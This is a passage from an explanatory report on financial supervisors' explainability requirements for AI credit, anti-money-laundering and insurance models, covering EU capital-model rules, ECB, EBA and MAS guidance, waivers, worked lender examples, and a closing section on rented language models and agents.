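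The examiner can also **remove a factor** by replacing the supposed main reason with a typical value and checking whether the estimate falls further than it does when other inputs are replaced. In the two-factor example, with typical values from applicants under 30, replacing her debt lowers the estimate by 14 points and replacing her history lowers it by 12, which fits the explanation that debt mattered most. With values from existing customers, replacing her debt lowers it by 9 points and replacing her history lowers it by 17, which fits the explanation that history mattered most. Both explanations pass. The test can identify an input that hardly affected the decision, but it can't show which comparison group the lender should have used.

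Retraining the model without the factor doesn't show how much the old model relied on it. If the lender removes income, the new model may infer nearly the same information from rent and account balances, and lose hardly any accuracy. Income could still have been the main reason for the old model's refusals.

### Why there is no agreed measure of correctness

Researchers measure stability in different ways. *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* rates LIME as the most stable method on the German Credit dataset, while *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* reports that SHAP was more stable on artificial data. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) calls LIME unstable because it alters the data at random. *A Benchmark Study on the Stability of Interpretability in Credit Scoring* (2025) attributes part of the problem to a lack of standardised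 evaluation methods. Agreed tests would make results easier to compare, and standards bodies could probably write some fairly soon.

Correctness is harder to standardise. The only complete account of a refusal is the full calculation through all five hundred trees, which no applicant could use. Every shorter account leaves something out, and people disagree about what it may leave out. In *Explainable AI Policy*, Witzel, Gonnet and Snider (2024) want an explanation to be complete, truthful, unambiguous and concise. (They run a company developing an alternative to post hoc methods, so they have an interest in criticising those methods.) These aims conflict when the model uses two hundred inputs, because people can follow only about seven rules at once, according to research that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite.

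Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that no explanation is uniquely correct, because many are compatible with the model's behaviour. A firm can use this freedom to give misleading explanations.

Under their argument, some explanations are still better than others. "Unsatisfactory payment history" would be false for Anna under any method. Once the model, the comparison group and the method for filling in missing inputs are fixed, each Shapley value is a definite number, so a supervisor can measure how far the lender's approximation is from it. The choice of comparison group depends on what the reader needs to know. Anna might learn most from being compared with people who only just got a loan, while DNB would probably want a comparison with the lender's whole portfolio.

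## Can a neutral rule still rule out a type of system?

Suppose a regulator required loan officers to be able to recalculate any credit score with pen and paper. The rule would not mention technology, but a lender could comply only by using a scorecard or a small decision tree. No financial regulator seems to go that far. The closest EU rules are the conditions for capital models, which a bank may use only with its supervisor's permission.

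### What EU law requires of a capital model

A bank that uses the internal ratings-based (IRB) approach calculates its capital for credit risk with its own models. It sorts borrowers into grades and estimates how likely the borrowers in each grade are to default. A formula turns these and other estimates into a minimum amount of capital. If its models underestimate defaults, the bank may hold too little capital to absorb its losses.

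The conditions in the Capital Requirements Regulation (CRR) don't name any type of model. Under Article 171, a bank must document its rating process well enough for third parties to understand why a borrower is in a particular grade, repeat the assignment and judge whether it is appropriate. Article 179 requires estimates to be "plausible and intuitive". Other articles require the bank to set out the theory behind a statistical model and to combine the model with human judgement.

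The concern is older than the current interest in AI. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues recall that the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, warned in 2001 that ratings from a "black box" would inspire no confidence if the bank's own staff did not understand it well.

Suppose our lender is a bank and wants to use its five-hundred-tree model to calculate capital. Article 171 raises the same difficulty as the PRA's documentation test, because an outsider could repeat every assignment without understanding it. Article 179 raises a different problem. The model assigns a higher risk to people who pay their rent on the 27th. If they do default more often, the estimate is accurate, but a supervisor may not find it intuitive. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite AFM and DNB's point that an unintuitive AI result can turn out to be better than a traditional model's estimate. The lender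 would have to find a reason for the pattern, such as irregular work, or risk having to give up an accurate model.

The European Banking Authority (EBA), which writes detailed rules and guidance for EU banks, reviewed these conditions in its *Discussion paper on machine learning for IRB models* (2021). It found that many of them were harder to meet with complex models, though this did not necessarily rule those models out. A bank might struggle to show a clear economic link between the inputs and the ratings. If more borrowers defaulted than the model predicted, the bank's validators might be unable to say why. The CRR also requires at least five years of history for estimating default rates, which a bank may not have for newer kinds of data. The EBA wanted supervisors to apply the conditions proportionately, so that a bank using machine learning only to clean its data would have less to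 prove than one using it for the whole prediction.

### Banks stayed away before anyone told them to

Many banks moved machine learning out of regulatory models and into areas such as debt collection before they knew what supervisors would accept. The EBA found this shift by comparing two industry surveys, from 2018 and 2019. The banks seem to have moved it because they expected a conflict with requirements that models be intuitive and based on economic theory.

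Banks could not easily find out from supervisors whether a machine learning model would be accepted. WatersTechnology's *EBA to consult on banks' machine learning use* reported that national authorities were giving conflicting guidance, which some said had led to an uneven playing field. One reply to the EBA's paper, an industry *Response to discussion on machine learning for IRB models*, called machine learning unlikely to be feasible without clear acceptance criteria or precedents. A second response with the same title described banks that were developing such models, or had nearly finished them, and were waiting to see whether they could submit them. Because banks could spend years on a model and then be refused, they excluded these models themselves, even though the CRR did not.

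The consultation results in the EBA's *Machine learning for IRB models* (2023) suggest that little had changed. Most banks with capital models still used variants of regression, partly because they doubted that anything more complex would comply. The EBA received only 14 responses, eight of them from associations, and advised caution in drawing conclusions.

The respondents mostly planned to explain complex models with the methods whose weaknesses were described in the previous section. Shapley values made up 40 per cent of the measures in the EBA's chart, better documentation 28 per cent, graphical tools 20 per cent and sensitivity analysis 8 per cent. The EBA presents these as shares of respondents, but 40 per cent of the 14 respondents is not a whole number, so they are probably shares of all the measures mentioned.

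AFM and DNB acknowledged in 2024 that the detailed rules for banks' and insurers' internal models can make some AI models difficult to use, and that the rules may have to change if those models prove to have added value. They describe the standards as "technology-agnostic" in the same report, but a standard can apply to every technology and still be much harder to meet with some of them.

The German authorities took a more relaxed view. Deutsche Bundesbank's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in the Financial Sector* (2020) said that "Black box is not a 'no go' if risks remain under control". It described the existing rules for capital models as technology-neutral and suitable for assessing machine learning. Outside capital models, the Bundesbank wanted supervisors to assess each use case by case, without prior approval, a position it said BaFin, Germany's financial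 supervisor, shared.

The Bundesbank reasoned that some uses don't need a perfect explanation, and that conventional models can also produce results that are far from obvious. It added that people also make decisions they can't fully explain, but take personal responsibility for them. It therefore insisted that humans remain responsible for a model's decisions, and that banks make up for missing transparency with stronger controls. It thought explanation methods could make a black box less opaque but never fully transparent.

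This is more permissive than the CRR for most uses of AI. For capital models, however, a German bank must meet Articles 171 and 179 of the CRR, like any other EU bank. If a supervisor reads "intuitive" strictly, a bank cannot satisfy that requirement with better controls.

### What Intesa Sanpaolo got approved

At least one large bank has had a complex model approved. Intesa Sanpaolo's *Response to discussion on machine learning for IRB models* reports that in 2021 the Italian bank's regulator validated a rating model for small businesses with some components built by machine learning. These components use XGBoost, a popular version of gradient boosting, so they belong to the same family as our lender's model. A similar model for retail customers was awaiting validation when the bank wrote its response.

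Intesa used XGBoost only to rank borrowers by risk, a step called risk differentiation. In the next step, risk quantification, a bank assigns each grade a probability of default based on the long-run average of actual default rates. If 2 per cent of the borrowers in a grade have defaulted in an average year, the estimate starts from 2 per cent, regardless of the model's output. A ranking mistake can still put a borrower in the wrong grade, but a supervisor can check the grade's estimate against history without understanding the model. Most of the EBA's respondents who used machine learning also used it only for ranking.

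The bank also kept the model fairly easy to follow. Its developers started with a list of possible inputs and dropped the less important ones, as long as the model performed about as well without them. They did not use unstructured data, such as free text. Staff judged whether the inputs made economic sense, and the bank compared the results with those of a traditional logistic regression. The bank chose retail customers and small businesses for the model because it had enough data on them and because employees rarely override their ratings.

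Intesa reported that XGBoost gave the best results for accuracy and stability, but did not say by how much. It asked supervisors to make approval technology-neutral, give proper weight to better performance, and not require "redundant" extra tests. A supervisor could reasonably make approval technology-neutral and still require extra tests. If a standard requires people to understand a model, a boosted model will need tests that a regression doesn't.

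### The ECB's conditions

The European Central Bank (ECB) has since explained how it interprets the rules. In July 2025, it added a section on machine learning to its guide to internal models because the industry had asked for clarification (ECB (2025), frequently asked questions). The guide is not law, and the ECB says it will take each bank's circumstances into account. According to its press release, ECB (2025), the two main conditions are that models must be adequately explainable and that their performance must justify their complexity.

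Under the second condition, the ECB could object to our lender's five-hundred-tree model if it ranked borrowers only slightly better than the old scorecard, even if every explanation were excellent. A scorecard doesn't have to pass this test because it has little complexity to justify.

A summary by a risk consultancy, iason's *Argo Collection* (2025), shows how much work the ECB expects:

- The bank must give an economic rationale for the model's structure and inputs.
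- Where complexity makes the model harder to explain, it must measure how much each input contributes, both for individual borrowers and across the portfolio. It must record the limits of the methods it uses.
- Validators must review the explanation methods themselves at least once a year.
- Developers, validators, auditors, users and senior managers all need enough expertise in machine learning for their roles.
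- An employee who wants to override a rating must understand what drives the model and use suitable explanation tools first.

The yearly review is a sensible response to what researchers have found about SHAP. A validator can ask why the bank chose a particular comparison group and whether the main reasons change when the software runs again. But for a small bank, this work may cost more than a better model saves. The rule would then keep small banks, but not large ones, from using complex models.

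Systems that keep retraining themselves come closest to being excluded. The EBA says that a bank must assess every update of a capital model under the rules on model changes. A significant change in the ranking of borrowers is material and needs approval, and the bank may not split it into smaller changes to avoid approval. According to iason, the ECB also expects banks to prevent material changes from taking effect automatically and to notice when many small changes add up to a material one. So a model that updates itself every night could stay in use only while its changes were minor, and someone at the bank would have to be able to tell whether they were. The EBA does allow self-training models as challengers, which a bank runs alongside the approved model for comparison.

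There is a good reason for this: a supervisor that approves a model has not approved whatever it later becomes.

The ECB has since shortened the wait for model changes. From 1 October 2026, banks may introduce material changes to their credit risk models shortly after submitting a complete application, according to A&O Shearman's *ECB streamlines how it supervises banks' internal models* (2026). Banks still have to apply for each material change. The ECB kept its expectations on machine learning when it updated its guide in June 2026, according to Management Solutions' *Updates to the supervisory guides on internal models (EGIM, EGAM and EGMA)*.

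### A limited permission

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues propose a compromise in which supervisors allow complex models that perform well but fall short on explainability to be used in capital calculations to a limited degree, in one of two ways. A ban would give banks less reason to develop these models for managing risk. The CRR strengthens this effect, because it requires the ratings behind a bank's capital to also play an essential role in its lending decisions.

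The first is to allow them only for certain risks and exposures. A supervisor might accept a boosted model for consumer loans, where thousands of defaults provide a good test, but not for loans to large companies, which rarely default. The latest version of the CRR set a precedent for such limits when it stopped banks from using their own estimates of losses on defaulted loans to other banks and large companies, whatever type of model produced them.

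The second is a stricter output floor. Under the existing Basel III floor, once it applies in full, a bank's total risk-weighted assets (its loans and other assets, adjusted for risk) cannot fall below 72.5 per cent of what the standard formula gives. Suppose our lender has 1 billion euros of consumer loans and no other business, and must hold capital of 8 per cent of its risk-weighted assets. In this invented example, the supervisor sets a floor of 85 per cent for complex models:

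| | Risk-weighted assets | Capital |
|---|---|---|
| Standard formula | €750 million | €60 million |
| Approved traditional model | €600 million | €48 million |
| Five-hundred-tree model, no floor | €450 million | €36 million |
| Five-hundred-tree model, 72.5% floor | €544 million | €43.5 million |
| Five-hundred-tree model, 85% floor | €637.5 million | €51 million |

With the ordinary floor, the new model saves the lender 4.5 million euros of capital compared with its traditional one. With the stricter floor, it requires 3 million more, so the lender has no financial reason to use it for this purpose. A floor can therefore exclude a type of system by making it too expensive. The stricter floor also makes the rule less neutral, because the supervisor has to decide which models are complex enough for it.

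A floor protects against a model that is too optimistic overall, even if nobody can find the error. But it doesn't help an applicant whom the model wrongly refuses.

### When a supervisor prefers one method

A supervisor can also undermine a neutral rule by accepting only the method it knows. The Dutch bank bunq accused DNB of this in a dispute over anti-money-laundering checks. Dutch law requires a bank to establish the purpose and nature of its relationship with a customer. DNB considered bunq's method inadequate and instructed it to comply. bunq (2022) described the case as being about modern technology, including AI, and called DNB's strategy antiquated and ineffective.

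On 18 October 2022, the Trade and Industry Appeals Tribunal, the highest court for such cases, ruled for bunq on this point. According to Vixio's *’A Historic Day’* (2022), it found that DNB had not proved that the screening method was unlawful. However, DNB's *Response to Tribunal ruling in bunq case* (2022) lists the breaches that the tribunal considered proven, which concerned the source of a customer's funds, the identity of a corporate customer's ultimate owners, and checks on politically exposed persons, such as ministers. Allen & Overy's *Bunq decision leaves room for financial institutions to tailor Customer Due Diligence* explains that bunq remained bound by the other parts of DNB's instruction.

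The ruling suggests that where the law sets a goal and leaves the method open, a supervisor has to show that the firm's method fails to meet the goal, not just that it differs from the usual one. The ruling did not approve bunq's system or AI in general. DNB said it would take the ruling into account in its talks with the sector about using technology against money laundering.

A bank that is free to choose its method may still apply it badly. In May 2025 DNB fined bunq 2.6 million euros for serious deficiencies in its anti-money-laundering controls between January 2021 and May 2022 (DNB's *Fine for bunq B.V. for insufficient customer due diligence* (2025)).

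The case would probably have gone differently for a capital model. DNB had to prove that bunq was breaking the law, whereas a bank that applies to use a capital model has to prove that it meets the conditions. If nobody can tell whether a model is "intuitive" enough, the doubt helps a bank accused of breaking the law but hurts one applying for permission. The same neutral wording can therefore exclude far more systems when a firm needs permission in advance.

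### The case for requiring readable models

If neutral rules exclude some systems anyway, a regulator could say which ones are allowed. The best-known argument for doing so comes from Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, who wrote in 2019 that people should stop explaining black boxes in high-stakes decisions and use inherently interpretable models instead.

She first argues that a post hoc explanation must be wrong some of the time. If it always matched the model, it would be equivalent to the model, and nobody would need the original. Our lender might explain its five-hundred-tree model with a simple set of rules that gives the same answer for 90 per cent of applicants. If the rate is the same among the 3,000 people the lender refuses, the rules would have approved 300 of them, so they cannot explain those refusals.

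Rudin also argues that a readable model need not be less accurate. She finds that simple and complex models often perform about equally well when the data consist of meaningful inputs, such as income and debts. A readable model also helps its developers find errors in the data and use what they learn to improve the model.

The evidence partly supports her. In 2018, the credit scoring company FICO released data on about 10,000 applications for home equity credit and invited researchers to build explainable models. Rudin's team reported that its readable model was as accurate as neural networks. In a broader comparison from 2025, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues tested seven common machine learning models against seven kinds of generalised additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each input. They found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability on twenty public datasets,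 though only some of these involved credit.

Results from a bank's own data are less favourable. In a 2021 study using data from a large Spanish bank, Alonso-Robisco and Carbó estimated that XGBoost could reduce the bank's required capital by 12.4 to 17 per cent compared with a form of logistic regression. They also found that more complex models did not always predict better. A capital saving benefits the bank, but it benefits everyone else only if the lower risk estimates are right. The regression may also not be the best readable model available.

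The result can depend on which model the opaque one is compared with. In an earlier example, a five-hundred-tree model prevented 400 more defaults a year than a scorecard. If a good additive model prevented 350 of those, the opaque model would prevent only 50 more. Accepting 50 more defaults a year might be reasonable in exchange for a model that staff can read.

Developers can also make a complex model easier to follow, for example by preventing it from lowering the estimated risk when a borrower misses more payments. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite 2025 research that proposes constraining a model's internal logic to improve both its predictions and its interpretability.

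### Why a list of permitted types would not work well

The Bundesbank's main reply to arguments like Rudin's is that simple models often don't reflect reality closely enough. A regulator who accepted her view would still have to define "interpretable", and listing permitted types of model would not be enough to do so. The EBA gives the example of a decision tree. With two levels of questions, a tree can use up to three inputs and give up to four predictions. With ten levels, it can use up to 1,023 inputs and give up to 1,024 predictions. A list that permitted single decision trees would permit both.

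A rule that banned certain types of system would give banks a strong reason to dispute how their systems are classified. Even what counts as AI is uncertain. In a November 2025 newsletter on how 13 banks use AI, the ECB noted that it was not yet clear whether logistic regression counts as AI under the AI Act.

The central bank of the United Arab Emirates considers a bought-in model unfit for purpose unless the firm fully understands it. This rule names no technology, but it could exclude a simple scorecard whose supplier keeps the points secret, while allowing a more complex model whose supplier discloses everything and trains the buyer's staff. The rule focuses on what the firm knows, which is closer to the real problem than the model's type. But a supervisor who took "fully" literally could reject almost any large model from an outside supplier.

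Rudin's policy proposals are more moderate than her slogan. She suggests that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should use a black box if an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would require firms that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. Both versions allow a complex model that is clearly better, and the ECB's existing condition that performance must justify complexity is similar.

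A lender that wants to keep its five-hundred-tree model has little reason to build a strong readable model to compare it with. It could use a ten-year-old scorecard instead and report a large improvement. The supervisor should therefore ask who built the readable model, whether they had the same data and about as much time as the team behind the five-hundred-tree model, and how both models performed on loans made after the training period.

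## How is one system assessed case by case?

A bank must get permission before it uses a capital model, but it can start using most other AI without it. So the firm usually makes the first assessment, and the supervisor checks it later, during an examination or after complaints. Authorities in Canada, France, Switzerland and Singapore have each published part of a method. Together, these parts give six steps: define the use, identify who needs an explanation, set the level required, examine the evidence, decide, and review the decision when something changes.

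### Defining the use

"Credit scoring model" is too vague a description to assess. Our lender could use its model of five hundred trees to refuse applicants automatically, to advise a loan officer, or only to set the order in which she opens files. The assessor needs to know what happens after each output, how many people it affects, who can reverse it, and how long an error could go unnoticed.

In 2023, OSFI, the Canadian supervisor, and the Global Risk Institute, a research organisation in Toronto, set out four factors for choosing a suitable level of explainability. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues list them as what needs to be explained, who the audience is, how material the use is, and how complex the model is. What needs to be explained may be a single decision or a general pattern. For example, a refused applicant wants to know why she was refused, while an actuary checking a price list wants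 to know how premiums rise with the age of a house.

Complexity is difficult to weigh because it can raise or lower the requirement. An assessor might demand more explanation of a complex model because its errors are harder to spot, or accept less because less is possible. The Dutch Banking Association asked for less to be required in 2019. It seems cleaner to base the amount of explanation a firm owes on how the system is used, and the amount of evidence needed to show that the explanation is right on the system's complexity. Adding up the points is enough evidence for a scorecard, but for a model made of five hundred decision trees, the lender has to rerun its explanation method, try other comparison groups and test the supposed reasons by changing the inputs.

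The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial supervisor, added a useful factor, which is how much a firm relies on the AI. Under its draft guidelines of November 2025, firms would rate each use of AI by that reliance and by its impact and complexity, according to Rahmat Lim's *MAS consults on proposed Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* (2025). The rating would determine the explainability required, according to Baker McKenzie's law firm summary, *Singapore*. A firm relies more on a model that decides than on one that advises. If our lender takes the loan officer out of the process, it relies more on the model, even though the model itself hasn't changed.

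MAS issued the final guidelines on 7 October 2026. They apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, and firms should decide how best to meet them given the nature and scale of their AI use (Tan, 2026, *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*). The expectations on oversight and risk management systems start on 7 October 2027. Those on controls over a system's life cycle, where the draft had put explainability, follow a year later (Digital Policy Alert, *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*). In March 2026, MAS had published a handbook with case studies, developed with a consortium of 24 banks, insurers and other organisations.

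### Finding the audience

According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, the Swiss financial supervisor FINMA assessed explainability in greater depth where firms had to justify decisions to investors, clients, employees, their auditors or FINMA itself. That covers nearly every system with serious consequences, because a supervisor or an auditor can ask about any of them. A tool that sorts an insurer's post would probably not be assessed in such depth.

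The deeper assessment examined what drove a system's results, or how the system behaved under different conditions, so that FINMA could judge whether the results were plausible and robust. An examiner could do the same at our lender by raising the mortgage rate from 3 to 6 per cent in a few hundred files. The estimates would not change, and in an afternoon she would have found a fault that the accuracy tests had missed.

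One system can have several audiences, and the assessor has to list them separately. A firm that tests its explanations only on its own data scientists will not find out whether applicants can use them.

### Setting the level

The French supervisor of banks and insurers, the ACPR, has published the most developed scale. Dupont, Fliche and Yang (2020), in *Governance of Artificial Intelligence in Finance*, an ACPR discussion document, distinguish four levels of explanation and tie the choice between them to the audience and the business risk:

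| Level | What the explanation provides | Example for our lender's model |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | What the system is for, and which outputs go with which inputs | A fact sheet and a chart of refusals by income and debt |
| Justification | Why the system produced a result | "With debts of 8,000 euros we would have approved the loan." |
| Approximation | Roughly how the model works | Contributions of the main inputs across the whole portfolio |
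| Replication | Enough detail about the code, model and data to demonstrate that the system works correctly | An auditor rebuilds the five hundred trees and gets the same scores |

The levels increase in depth, but a deeper explanation isn't better for every reader. Anna, the refused applicant, would gain nothing from replication, while an auditor could hardly begin an audit with only the sentence about debts of 8,000 euros.

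Dupont and colleagues also point out that the level a firm chooses limits its choice of technology, and particularly affects how simple the algorithm has to be.

In the Financial Stability Institute's paper, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest a coarser approach, which sorts uses into tiers by risk, as many firms already do with their models. The highest standard would apply where a firm will probably have to explain decisions to outsiders, such as customers or regulators, or where wrong outputs could cost a lot of money. CDBF's *Explainability of an AI system*, a Swiss legal commentary on the paper, gives a chatbot that only employees use as an example of a low-risk use.

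Pérez-Cruz and colleagues illustrate the idea with a chart that plots the complexity of the models in several uses against the explainability a supervisor might require. Its scales are relative, so a firm can learn from it that one use needs more explanation than another, but not whether 80 or 95 correct explanations out of 100 would be enough. Somebody still has to set the required number for each use, preferably before seeing the test results.

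### Examining the evidence

Dupont and colleagues recommend auditing a system both analytically and empirically. In the analytical part, the auditor reviews the source code, data and documentation. In the empirical part, she applies explanation methods and tests the system as a black box, using challenger models and benchmark datasets she has built.

An auditor, unlike the lender, gains nothing from a weak challenger. She could train an additive model on the lender's loan files and see how close it comes to the lender's model. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues propose that developers justify a complex model similarly, by comparing it with challengers in scenarios with substantially different inputs. The five-hundred-tree model might perform clearly better on loans from a calm year but lose that advantage once incomes fall and mortgage rates double.

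A benchmark dataset for lending might contain 2,000 invented applications, including pairs that differ only in the postcode. A supervisor could compare lenders' models directly by running each one on this dataset. This would take work, because our lender's two hundred inputs include a year of account payments that a competitor may not collect. Firms could also tune their models to the benchmark once they knew what was in it.

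Explainability is only one of the ACPR's four criteria, along with data management, performance and stability. Dupont and colleagues warn that a firm usually cannot maximise all four at once. In their workshops with financial firms, they also found that bias detection was at an early stage, so an assessor should ask for a comparison between groups as well as explanations.

The ACPR conceded that a supervisor would need theoretical and practical expertise in data science to make these assessments. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues add that even inherently interpretable models can be hard to understand.

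### Approval, conditions or a waiver

If the explanation meets the required level, the firm can approve the system and the supervisor has no reason to object on grounds of explainability. If it falls far short, the firm should choose another system or another use. Most difficult cases lie in between, and for these the firm might restrict the model to advising staff, cap the size of the loans it can approve, or drop inputs nobody can explain.

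For some of these cases, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues propose an explainability waiver, or permission to use a system that falls somewhat short of the standard in return for other safeguards. OSFI already allows something similar when it accepts compensating measures.

The waiver has two demanding conditions. The gap in explainability must be limited, given the risk of the use, and the model must perform "unambiguously and significantly better" than simpler, more traditional models. Neither condition sets a numerical threshold, and CDBF advises caution about the idea of a limited gap. The performance condition may exclude more systems than it first appears to. OSFI and the Global Risk Institute doubt that complex models always predict better than interpretable ones, so the firm should have to prove in each case that its model does.

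The firm would also need safeguards, and each of them covers a different failure:

- Repeatability tests expose reasons that change from one run to the next, but not reasons that are consistently wrong.
- A circuit breaker stops the model automatically in extreme situations. Our lender normally refuses 30 per cent of applicants, so it could halt the model when refusals pass 40 per cent in a day. This would catch a data feed that broke for everyone, but not one that recorded zero income for the 2 per cent who are self-employed.
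- Human oversight helps only if people are willing to disagree with the model. Dupont and colleagues observe that employees may feel more responsible when they contradict an algorithm than when they confirm it. A supervisor should ask how often loan officers overrule the score. If they did so twice in a thousand cases, the lender might as well not have them.
- For uses that could seriously harm the firm or its customers, the firm must be ready to stop using the model quickly once it finds a flaw. An insurer that has kept only five of its forty claims assessors could not honestly promise this.

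A supervisor can waive only its own standard, not the GDPR or Regulation B, so a waiver would not help a lender that cannot tell applicants the true reasons they were refused.

### Reviewing after a change

An approval applies to one system in one use, and both can change. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a change to an AI model, especially when the model updates itself as new data arrive.

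Retraining and new inputs are obvious triggers for a review, but others are easier to miss. If our lender lowers its cut-off from 8 to 6 per cent, it will refuse more people even though the model hasn't changed. Applicants may also receive different reasons for the same decisions if the lender switches its SHAP comparison group.

The lender could keep a fixed set of 500 files and run them through every new version. It might require a full reassessment if more than 10 decisions changed, or if the main reasons changed in more than 50 files. The lender should compare each new version with the one the assessors approved, because comparing it with last month's version would let the model drift a long way in small steps.

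### One type of model in three uses

Suppose our lender belongs to a group that also owns an insurer. One team builds three gradient-boosted models, each with five hundred trees and two hundred inputs, and trains them on different data. The lender uses one to rank alerts about possible money laundering and another to refuse consumer loans without human involvement. The insurer uses the third to set prices for home insurance.

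| | Money-laundering alerts | Consumer loans | Home insurance prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who needs the explanation | Investigators, compliance staff, DNB | Applicants, reviewing staff, validators, supervisors | Actuaries, customers who ask, supervisors |
| Level | Justification for investigators, approximation for compliance staff | Justification for applicants, approximation for validators, replication for auditors | Approximation for actuaries, justification for customers |
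| Main evidence | Full investigation of a random sample of low-ranked alerts | Repeated explanations, tested changes to files, comparison of groups, a strong challenger | Comparison with the traditional price list, effect of single inputs, claims data |
| Likely outcome | Approval with permanent sampling | No automatic refusals | Approval within price limits |

**Money-laundering alerts.** The bank's existing rules produce 1,000 alerts a week. Investigators fully examine the 400 that the model ranks highest and close the other 600 after a brief look. They need to know why an alert ranks high so they can start with the relevant transactions, such as a series of cash deposits just under a reporting limit. The customer gets no explanation, since a bank must not tip off someone it suspects.

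The main danger is missing suspicious cases among the 600 low-ranked alerts, so each week the bank picks 50 of them at random and investigates them fully. After ten weeks it has examined 500 of 6,000 low-ranked alerts and found 2 that were suspicious, which suggests that about 24 of the 6,000 were. In the same period, the top-ranked alerts produced 400 suspicious cases. An assessor would probably approve this, because the bank can measure its errors without a full explanation of the model. Dupont and colleagues reported a proven operational gain from machine learning in their workshops on money-laundering alerts, though they thought firms had to re-examine how they report suspicions and freeze assets. If the bank froze accounts automatically based on the score, the assessment would have to start again.

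**Consumer loans.** The applicant has a legal right to reasons, and they must be true. The lender's own standard is that the three main reasons must stay the same in 90 per cent of refusals when it reruns SHAP. In a test on 300 refusals, they stayed the same in 243, or 81 per cent.

The lender probably would not get a waiver. A gap of nine points might count as limited, but the five-hundred-tree model is hardly "unambiguously and significantly better" than an additive model that the auditor trained on the same files. The tree model prevents only 50 more defaults per 100,000 loans, and a lead this small could disappear in another year. The lender would probably be allowed to use the tree model to approve applications and advise staff, while a loan officer decides every case that the model would refuse. At ten minutes each, 3,000 such cases would take 500 hours, which gives the lender a good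 reason to try the additive model instead.

DNB would also want evidence about the loans that the model approves, such as how it treats high mortgage rates.

**Home insurance prices.** A wrong price does less damage than a wrong refusal, but customers seldom notice one because they don't know what they would otherwise have paid. The explanation must therefore mainly serve the actuaries. They might find that the model charges 35 euros more to people who apply on an expensive phone. These customers may own more valuable things, or the higher price may reflect what they can afford. The actuaries can use an explanation method to find the 35 euros, but not to determine which reason is behind it. For that, they have to compare claims from customers with and without expensive phones at the same insured value.

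Dupont and colleagues point out that insurers may not legally steer the sales process by a customer's capacity to pay, and they consider maximising sales revenue a probably inappropriate goal for an algorithm used in selling insurance. An assessor should therefore also ask whether the developers trained the model to predict claims or to increase revenue.

The insurer can use its traditional price list to limit the harm. If the list gives a premium of 540 euros and the model gives 620, a limit of 10 per cent either way brings the price down to 594. Approval seems likely with such a limit, provided the model uses the phone as an input only if the claims data support it. Bird & Bird's *Singapore*, a law firm summary, lists credit decisions and underwriting among the uses that would face stricter standards under the MAS draft, so an assessor in Singapore might ask for more.

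### Where competent assessors differ

Two careful assessors could review the same loan files and disagree about whether the lender passes. In 39 of the 57 refusals where the main reasons changed, the reason that dropped out and the one that replaced it differed by less than 0.2 points. One assessor ignores these near-ties because they make no real difference to the applicant. By her count the reasons held in 282 of 300 cases, or 94 per cent, and the lender passes. Her colleague replies that the applicant receives a letter with three reasons, not the scores behind them, and that the standard was meant to prevent different letters about the same decision. By his count the reasons held in 81 per cent of cases, and the lender fails.

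They could also disagree about which model should serve as the challenger. The five-hundred-tree model prevents 400 more defaults in 100,000 loans than the lender's old scorecard, which looks like a clear improvement. The difference falls to 50 only when somebody builds a better readable model, and an assessor might reasonably doubt whether a firm should lose its waiver because of a model it has never used.

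Assessors could disagree about how much the bank relies on the model for money-laundering alerts. One could rate the reliance as low because investigators make every decision, while another could say that the model in effect decides about the 600 alerts that get only a brief look. The sample doesn't settle the disagreement, because with just 2 suspicious alerts among 500, the bank could plausibly have missed anywhere from about 3 to 87.

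These disagreements are about what the standard is for, and none of them comes from carelessness or a lack of technical knowledge. A later section discusses whether a regulator should settle such questions in advance.

### Records for a third person

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues want a firm's documentation to let supervisors assess why a model made specific predictions. For a Swiss bank, CDBF recommends classifying all uses of AI, setting explainability thresholds for each risk category, having the systems reviewed independently, and recording the reasons for any exemption along with the measures taken to reduce the risk. To check a disputed assessment, a third person would need rather more detail:

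- a description of the use, including what happens after each output and who can reverse it
- the required level for each audience, with the date on which the firm set it
- the exact version of the model, the test files, and the settings of the explanation method, including the comparison group and the random starting points
- the results for each file, and not just the percentage
- who built the challenger, with what data and in how much time
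- any objections from people who disagreed with the decision
- the conditions of the approval, and who checks them

The date shows whether the lender chose its 90 per cent target before or after it saw the results. If it later lowered the target to 80, the records should contain both figures and the reason for the change. Storing refused applicants' files also means keeping personal data for longer, so the lender may have to remove the names and keep only a sample.

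With these records, an examiner who had never met the two assessors could rerun the test on the 300 refusals and reproduce both results, 81 and 94 per cent. She would see that neither assessor had miscounted and that the lender's standard had no rule for near-ties. She could then require the lender to add one before its next test.

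## Does the approach work for bought-in language models and agents?

The examiner could reproduce both assessors' results because the lender had kept the exact version of its model. A lender that rents a language model over the internet usually can't keep a copy, and the supplier may withdraw the version it used before anyone complains about a decision.

Suppose our lender adds two such systems. The first reads the bank statements and letters that applicants send in, summarises them and rates each file "high risk" or "low risk". The second is an agent, which can also take actions. It chats with customers who have fallen behind on their loans and can postpone a payment, refund a late fee or pass the case to an employee. Both run on the same rented model.

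### What the lender cannot see

The lender knows which loans it used to train its five-hundred-tree model, but it doesn't know which texts the supplier used to train the language model. If the system rates taxi drivers as risky, the cause could be a pattern in those texts, a later round of training at the supplier, or a careless sentence in the lender's own instructions. The lender can rewrite its instructions and see whether the ratings change. It depends on the supplier to investigate the other two causes, and the supplier may not know the answer either. A supplier can make a secret scorecard readable by disclosing its points, but a language model consists of billions of numbers that nobody can simply read.

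Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required most suppliers of general-purpose models to tell companies that build on a model about its capabilities, limitations and training data. This information can help our lender decide whether the model suits the job, but it won't explain a rating. Dutch law still holds the lender responsible for the work it outsources.

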